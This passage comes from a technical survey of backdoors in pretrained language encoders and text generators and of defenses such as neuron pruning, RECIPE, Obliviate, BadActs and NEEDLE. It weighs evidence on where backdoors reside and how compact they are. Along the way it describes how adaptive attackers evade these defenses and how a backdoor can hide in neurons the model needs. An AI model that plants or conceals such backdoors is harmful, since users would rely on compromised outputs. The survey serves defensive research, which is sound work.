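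Neither group tested BadActs on a task-agnostic backdoor. POR and NeuBA move the CLS vector so far that detection should be easy, but clipping might not restore the right label. If every entry of the target vector lies within its own clean range, clipping the last layer leaves the vector unchanged, even if the combination of entries is unusual. BadActs would then have to interrupt the shift in earlier layers.

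### What each defense requires and leaves behind

| Defense | Clean data | Extra computing | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning before fine-tuning | unlabeled general text | one run over the texts | selected neurons gone, others unchanged |
| RECIPE | unlabeled general text | 4 to 10 passes of further pretraining | backdoor largely removed from the encoder |
| Obliviate | the user's labeled training data | two extra terms in the training loss | encoder still backdoored |
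| BadActs | a small validation set from the task | fitting the bounds once, then checking every text | unchanged |

None of the four methods needs the trigger, but the published settings for pruning and RECIPE depend on the attack, whereas Obliviate and BadActs set their limits from clean data. Only pruning and RECIPE suit a platform that wants to publish a safer encoder. If a user protects a classifier with Obliviate and then shares the frozen encoder, the backdoor is still intact in it.

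Each group also tested its defense against an attacker who knew of it. Zhu and colleagues added RECIPE's penalty to POR's training, and after the repair the best trigger succeeded 16.9% of the time on SST-2, about as often as with ordinary POR. Kim and colleagues strengthened the encoder's weights and made the attack less dependent on attention. Obliviate still held the maximum ASR to 2.8% with adapters and 3.1% with prefix-tuning, but it reached 16.1% with LoRA. BadActs weakened more when the attacker trained the model to produce activations for triggered texts that were closer to clean ones. Accuracy on triggered SST-2 texts fell by 1.4 to 13.6 points, depending on the trigger.

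These tests cover only attacks that the defenders designed. None of those attacks placed the backdoor in neurons the model needs to process clean inputs, which is the approach that defeated pruning in 2018. This approach might also work against RECIPE, because the pretraining loss would protect those neurons from the penalty.

A low ASR straight after a repair may also be temporary. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested fine-pruning and three other weight repairs on backdoors in LoRA modules for large language models. All four lowered the ASR, but the backdoor returned every time after one pass of further training. RECIPE's results are somewhat more reassuring because Zhu and colleagues measured them after three passes of fine-tuning on clean task data, though they did not test whether other kinds of training would bring the backdoor back.

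## How concentrated the backdoor is

Deleting neurons is a good way to remove a backdoor if only a few neurons produce it. RECIPE and Obliviate weakened backdoors without locating them, so their results don't show how many neurons are involved. Nobody appears to have measured that number directly for POR, NeuBA or BadPre. The indirect evidence comes from experiments that swap, reset or delete parts of a network, and from recent work on text generators.

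### Counting the contributors

Run the encoder on a text with and without the trigger, and let d be the unit vector that points from the clean CLS vector to the triggered one. The distance between the two vectors is the trigger's push. A transformer builds its output vector by adding the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward neurons to the vector it started with, a sum that Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, write out for language models. The push is therefore a sum too. If the trigger changes the activation of neuron i at CLS by Δh_i, that neuron contributes

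p_i = Δh_i·(u_i·d)

where u_i is the neuron's column of W2. An attention head contributes the change in its output vector, measured along d in the same way. The CLS token's own embedding is identical in both runs and drops out. Dividing each contribution by the total push gives its share s_j, and the shares add up to 1. In BERT this is an approximation, because the network rescales the vector after every addition, and the calculation has to treat that rescaling as fixed.

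A standard way to summarize how evenly a total is divided is the effective number of contributors:

N_eff = (Σ|s_j|)² / Σ s_j²

Economists use the same formula to express how many firms effectively share a market. The absolute values are there because some neurons may push against the target. These invented cases show how the measure behaves:

| Shares of the push | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9 |
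| 100 shares of 0.01 | 100 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.7, and 3,000 shares of 0.0001 | 2.0 |

As the last case shows, pruning can fail even when the effective number is low. Deleting the one large contributor leaves 30% of the push, spread over 3,000 neurons that no ranking would identify. For a text close to the boundary between two classes, 30% may be enough to change the label.

The measure also misses neurons that act early. Suppose one neuron in layer 3 detects "cf" at the token's own position, attention carries the signal to CLS, and 1,000 neurons in later layers respond with equal contributions. The effective number is 1,000, or slightly more with the attention heads, but deleting the single detector would stop the attack. A researcher therefore also needs to know the smallest number of neurons whose removal stops the backdoor and the smallest number that can produce it alone. These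 two counts and the effective number can be very different for the same backdoor.

### One direction, thousands of neurons

Papers on language models often report that a behavior lies along a single direction in activation space. POR and NeuBA come close to this by design at the encoder's output, since each trigger has one target vector. However, one can infer very little from this about how many neurons the backdoor involves.

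A push of 10 units along d could come from a single neuron, if its column u_i pointed along d and its activation rose enough, or from 2,000 neurons supplying 0.005 units each. Those 2,000 columns could point mostly in other directions, with their components perpendicular to d partly canceling out. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 along any given direction, so nearly every neuron in BERT has a column with some component along d by chance. Training can use that component by slightly changing the neuron's activation.

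Removing a direction is therefore a different operation from removing neurons. To stop a feed-forward block from writing along d, one replaces each column of W2:

u_i → u_i − (d·u_i)·d

and treats the bias b2 the same way. This changes every neuron in the block and deletes none of them. Each keeps the part of its output that is perpendicular to d. A backdoor could be easy to remove like this and still be impossible to prune, because the neurons that carry it are ones the classifier needs.

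### Tracing a POR backdoor through BERT

A backdoor could in principle sit in BERT's embedding table. The embeddings contain about 24 million of BERT-base's 110 million parameters, and an attacker could simply give the trigger an unusual vector there. Shen and colleagues tested this by building two hybrids from a clean BERT and one with the POR backdoor, exchanging their embedding layers. They then ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through all the models and compared the output vectors by cosine similarity:

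| Hybrid | Compared with | Clean texts | Triggered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored embeddings, clean layers | clean BERT | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Backdoored embeddings, clean layers | backdoored BERT | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Clean embeddings, backdoored layers | clean BERT | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Clean embeddings, backdoored layers | backdoored BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Replacing the backdoored model's embeddings with clean ones did not change its output for triggered texts, so the backdoor is entirely in the transformer layers, not the embedding table. However, the experiment treated all 12 layers as one block. Swapping one layer or a range of layers at a time would have narrowed the location further.

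The attention maps for the trigger "uw" roughly show the order of events. The trigger's two pieces connect in the first three layers, and CLS attends to the trigger from layer 7 on. Shen and colleagues use "star" for the piece that CLS attends to and "planets" for the pieces that strengthen it. A third kind of piece, the "comet", does not affect the attack.

To find the reason, the researchers examined the token vectors for the trigger "Don Quixote", which BERT splits into four tokens. In layer 11 of the backdoored model, these four vectors were very similar to one another, and more similar to the CLS vector than the vectors of other tokens were. A clean BERT showed no such pattern. The researchers believe that CLS attends to one of the trigger tokens because the others make that token's vector more similar to the CLS vector.

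On this account the backdoor has at least two stages. Early layers assemble the trigger and later layers pass it to CLS, so a defender might only need to break one stage. But the maps come from single example sentences, and they add up all 12 heads in a layer, so they can't show whether one head or all of them carry the signal. Shen and colleagues also write that a single neuron will not significantly affect the output, which would mean the backdoor is spread out. They offer this as a reason their attack should evade one detector, but they report no experiment that tests the claim.

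### Resetting the top of the network

If the backdoor is near the output, a defender could replace the top layers of the encoder with random weights and retrain those layers during fine-tuning. Standard implementations of BERT have one more pretrained layer, the pooler, between the final CLS vector and the classification layer. The pooler multiplies the vector by a 768 × 768 matrix and applies the tanh function. It has about 590,000 parameters, only half a percent of the encoder's total.

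Zhang and colleagues tried resetting the pooler, the last transformer layer, or both in a BERT with the NeuBA backdoor. Resetting the pooler worked best. The table compares it with attacks on a BERT that has no backdoor, which indicate how low the rates could go:

| Class the attacker wants | No defense | Pooler reset | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive | 100.0% | 58.0% | 13.0% |
| SST-2, negative | 93.0% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
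| OLID, offensive | 99.9% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| OLID, inoffensive | 91.9% | 75.9% | 30.4% |
| Enron, spam | 99.2% | 26.7% | 1.8% |
| Enron, not spam | 92.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

Accuracy on clean text hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT stores the backdoor mainly in its top layers.

The figures may have a different explanation. On each dataset the attack still worked fairly well for one of the two classes, and on SST-2 and Enron it failed almost completely for the other. This would happen if triggered texts still reached the pooler with unusual CLS vectors, and the new pooler happened to send most of them to the same side of the class boundary. The reset would then have broken the link between each trigger and its target vector without removing the shift in the CLS vectors.

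A retest by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading, at least for POR. They reset the last layer, the pooler, or combinations of the two, and report one result per task. These are averages over their nine tasks, with pruning from the same comparison alongside:

| Attack | No defense | Top reset | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 45.2% | 35.0% | 17.7% |
| POR-1 | 90.3% | 86.5% | 54.0% |
| POR-2 | 91.0% | 80.7% | 45.6% |

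POR-1 still succeeded on 98.95% of triggered SST-2 texts and on every triggered text in OLID. On Enron its success rate even rose, from 58.6% to 71.1%. The exceptions were two spam datasets for POR-2, where the rate fell from 98.1% to 44.6% on Lingspam and from 35.4% to 18.9% on Enron. (The AG News figure after the reset is 77.61% for both versions of POR, which may be a copying error.)

Resetting the top of the network to random weights removes any push the attacker trained into it, so if the attack survives, most of the push must already be in the CLS vector when it reaches the top. This agrees with the attention maps, where CLS starts to attend to the trigger in layer 7, and with Zhu and colleagues' finding that clearing the last feed-forward block left POR and NeuBA intact. Pruning neurons throughout the network lowered attack success much more than resetting the top did, even though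 the pruning was guided only by activity on clean text.

The location also seems to depend on the architecture. Resetting the last layer of VGGNet, the convolutional image network, left NeuBA's success rate at 97.8% or more on all three image tasks. When Zhang and colleagues used a version of VGGNet with batch normalization, all the triggers tended to produce the same class, and the batch normalization parameters had grown much larger than in a clean network. They guess that the backdoor is stored in those parameters. BERT has no batch normalization, so the same attack has to change other parameters.

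### Small circuits in text generators

The best evidence for compact backdoors comes from large language models that generate text. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) searches for the smallest set of units that a backdoor needs. It attaches a switch to every unit in the attention and feed-forward modules and trains the switches by gradient descent, using 100 examples and the known trigger. One set of switches is trained to find a network that behaves normally even when the trigger is present, and a second set to find a small circuit that produces the backdoor's behavior on its own. A penalty keeps the number of removed units low.

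They planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A nonsense phrase made the model refuse a request, the string "cf" made it give harmful answers, and rewriting a news item as poetry made it assign the wrong topic. The table shows success rates before and after removing the units that the search had found, on the kind of text used in training and on other text:

| Model and backdoor | Units removed | Similar text | Other text |
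|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100 → 0.0% | 100 → 0.4% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6 → 5.5% | 96.1 → 5.5% |
| Llama, wrong topic | 0.14% | 100 → 15.2% | 100 → 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8 → 1.2% | 99.6 → 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6 → 6.3% | 89.5 → 6.3% |
| Qwen, wrong topic | 0.08% | 100 → 10.9% | 100 → 6.6% |

The models kept most of their general ability. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to 72.0% after the refusal backdoor was removed.

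A small percentage of a large model is still a lot of units. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden feed-forward units each, for a total of about 459,000. 0.42% of those is roughly 1,900 units, and Yu and colleagues also count units in the attention modules. The same percentage of BERT-base's feed-forward neurons would be 155.

The circuit that could produce the refusals without the rest of the model contained about 1.7% of Llama's units and 6.8% of Qwen's. That is 4 times as many units as the researchers had to remove to stop the backdoor in Llama, and 38 times as many in Qwen. Some of this difference is expected, because a circuit working alone also has to produce a grammatical refusal. Still, it means that the removed units were probably a bottleneck rather than the whole mechanism, and the bottleneck is more useful for a defender to find.

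One check left out the technique that keeps each switch strictly on or off during training. The search again reduced attack success to zero, this time by removing even fewer neurons. But Llama's mathematics score also fell from 72.0% to zero, so the backdoor had stopped working because the model itself no longer worked. Other pruning studies could mistake this kind of failure for successful removal of a backdoor.

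NEEDLE, a directional method by Kim, Lampos and Drayson, assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. For each layer, it averages the model's activations over responses to prompts with the trigger, does the same for those prompts without the trigger, and takes the difference as the backdoor direction. It then edits the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward modules in layers 12 to 34 so that they no longer write along that direction. The edit preserves the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, because these overlap with the backdoor direction. Removing the backdoor direction without this protection made the model give harmful answers 14 percentage points more often.

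NEEDLE lowered the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. It reduced the models' performance on standard tests by less than 1%. The highest remaining success rate was 15.5%, for a backdoor that makes Qwen refuse. For that backdoor, the direction to remove largely coincides with the directions to protect.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson conclude that a single direction can largely capture a backdoor. However, they use one direction per layer and edit two matrices in each of 23 layers. The edit removes the part of every feed-forward neuron's output that lies along its layer's direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these backdoors occupy few dimensions, but it doesn't show that they occupy few neurons. The method also averages over the words of the response, so each direction partly reflects what the model is writing.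 If a backdoor makes the model insult the user, removing these directions may suppress the insult without affecting the neurons that recognize the trigger.

### Why encoders may be different

These generators differ from a backdoored BERT in ways that could make their backdoors more compact.

Most of the backdoors use something the model could already do. A chat model can refuse requests, so the attacker only has to connect the trigger to refusal, and a small number of units might be enough. POR and NeuBA instead train the encoder to respond to the trigger with a vector it never outputs on ordinary text, whatever else the input contains. More of the network may have to change for the trigger to override the content of any sentence.

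The attackers also trained the models differently. Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors with 1,000 samples, a tenth of them poisoned, and used LoRA modules of rank 16. Such a module can change a weight matrix's output only within 16 dimensions, so the method itself makes the backdoor low-dimensional. Kim, Lampos and Drayson also used LoRA in their main experiments. NeuBA's training, in contrast, ran for 40,000 steps of 160 texts, or 6.4 million texts, and could change every weight in BERT. Long training on all parameters can spread the backdoor more widely, but doesn't necessarily do so.

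A POR or NeuBA encoder also usually has six to nine triggers, each with its own target vector, whereas each backdoor in these generators has a single behavior. Even if each trigger needed only 50 neurons, nine triggers with no neurons in common would need 450.

A defender of an encoder must also meet a stricter test of success. A generator's backdoor fails once the model stops producing the attacker's text, but an encoder's backdoor remains useful against a classifier as long as it shifts the CLS vector consistently. Removing the largest contributors might therefore stop a refusal backdoor but leave a task-agnostic one working.

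Both methods use the trigger to find what they remove, so a defender who has only clean text could miss a backdoor circuit in BERT even if it is compact.

### What survival after pruning implies

Zhu and colleagues counted at most about 2,000 trigger-only neurons, but the backdoor may be less compact than this suggests. Their count leaves out neurons that fire only at other positions, and many neurons still responded after RECIPE had nearly stopped the attack.

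On SST-2, the best POR and NeuBA triggers still worked about two thirds of the time after the heaviest pruning. This seems to suggest that the backdoor is spread throughout the encoder, though surviving pruning may not be enough to establish that.

But a backdoor in a handful of neurons could survive too, if those neurons are active enough on clean text to escape the ranking. A simple calculation separates the two cases. Let n neurons each supply an equal share of the push, and let the ranking be unrelated to the backdoor, so that each neuron has an even chance of deletion. On average half the push remains. The standard deviation of the remaining share is

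1 / (2√n)

which is 25 percentage points for n = 4 and 1.6 points for n = 1,000. A widely spread backdoor would lose close to half its push for every trigger. With only a few neurons per trigger, some triggers would lose nearly everything and others almost nothing.

In some tests, the triggers had very unequal success rates after pruning. After Zhu and colleagues deleted a third of the neurons in the NeuBA encoder, its best trigger worked far more often on HSOL than the other five did on average. This fits a backdoor that relies on a few neurons per trigger better than one spread evenly across neurons. It isn't conclusive, because the target vectors also lie at different distances from the class boundary, so success rates can differ even if pruning reduces how far each trigger moves the CLS vector by the same amount. Measuring that movement directly after pruning would avoid this problem.

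The result of Pleiter and colleagues' study of tabular data is similarly ambiguous. They had to prune half of the feed-forward outputs in FT-Transformer before the backdoor disappeared, which could mean that it depended on many outputs or on a single output that happened to rank in the middle. Only the shape of the pruning curve could distinguish these cases, because the backdoor's success should decline gradually in the first but stay high in the second until about half of the outputs are pruned, then collapse.

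Both results show that dormancy is an inefficient way to find these backdoors. Whether the backdoor neurons are few or many, pruning neurons in order of activity on clean text, starting with the least active, removes enough of them only after deleting a large part of the network.

### Backdoors that use existing parts

A compact backdoor can still be hard to prune if the model also uses its parts for other tasks. The best-documented example is the set of generators with Latin triggers for French and German output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the attention heads most important for the trigger with those most important for continuing text already in French or German.

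For each case the researchers took the ten heads with the largest effect and measured the overlap between sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so three to six of the ten heads were in both sets. The expected index by chance is below 0.01.

At most ten heads stood out in any of these experiments, so by this measure the trigger's effect on attention is concentrated. But removing the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German. French was hardly affected in the two larger models, which the paper attributes to the large amount of French in their training data.

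Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors share parts with a model's normal abilities. Yu and colleagues found that the units they removed had little to do with mathematics or general knowledge, while NEEDLE's backdoor directions overlapped with those for refusing harmful requests. These findings are compatible because a backdoor that produces refusals or insults has more in common with the model's safety behavior than with arithmetic. The related ability is harder to identify for POR, because its target vectors consist entirely of +1 and −1 and don't correspond to any normal text.

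Different triggers may also rely on some of the same parts of a model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models. They then removed one at a time by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the backdoors that switch to upper or lower case. The same amount of training without any trigger had no such effect.

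Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", remained almost fully effective when Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds. An encoder backdoor that produces a fixed target vector arguably resembles these more than it resembles a backdoor that changes the output language, so it would be less likely to share a mechanism with other backdoors.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless think that triggers in encoders share a mechanism. They argue that all the triggers lead into one dense region of the output space, so training against the triggers they recovered also disables the ones they missed. Their searches sometimes found words that set off the backdoor but that nobody had planted, which they suspect come from the combined effect of several triggers during training. If the triggers do converge, the neurons that detect "cf" may be specific to "cf", while the later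 neurons that move the CLS vector serve many triggers, so a defender would do better to target the later ones.

### Attention heads as part of the path

All of this assumes that deleting feed-forward neurons can interrupt the backdoor. Some of the backdoor's effect may come directly from attention heads, which this pruning leaves untouched.

Some defenses therefore target heads instead, including the one in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models* (2024). *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares six ways of choosing which heads to prune. Its gradient-based method weakened a backdoor, and Lyu and colleagues weakened one by removing the heads that attend to the trigger. Much of the attack survived in both cases, so the removed heads, too, carried only part of the backdoor.

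In text generators, removing a small share of attention heads can suppress a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 method, Backdoor Attribution, that can do this by removing about 3% of the heads. Yu and colleagues got a similar figure when they restricted their search to whole heads in Llama. Removing 3.6% of them, about 37 of 1,024, lowered the success of the refusal backdoor from 100% to 6.6%. Removing 0.42% of individual units had lowered it to zero, so removing whole heads was somewhat less precise. Three percent of BERT-base's 144 heads would be only about four, probably too few to carry six or nine separate triggers.

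In Lamparth and Reuel's three-layer generators, the first and third feed-forward modules shifted the predictions towards negative words after the trigger, while the attention modules did not. But when the researchers froze the feed-forward modules while planting the backdoor, the models still learned a weak version of it. Training took 50% longer, and the trigger produced 60% fewer negative words among the top predictions. A backdoor's location therefore depends partly on which weights could change during the attack.

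An attacker who wants to avoid pruning has the same flexibility. The image attack DF-LoGiT relies on neurons designed to stay idle on clean images, while the backdoor in *Temporal Poisoning* uses neurons that are also active on clean data.
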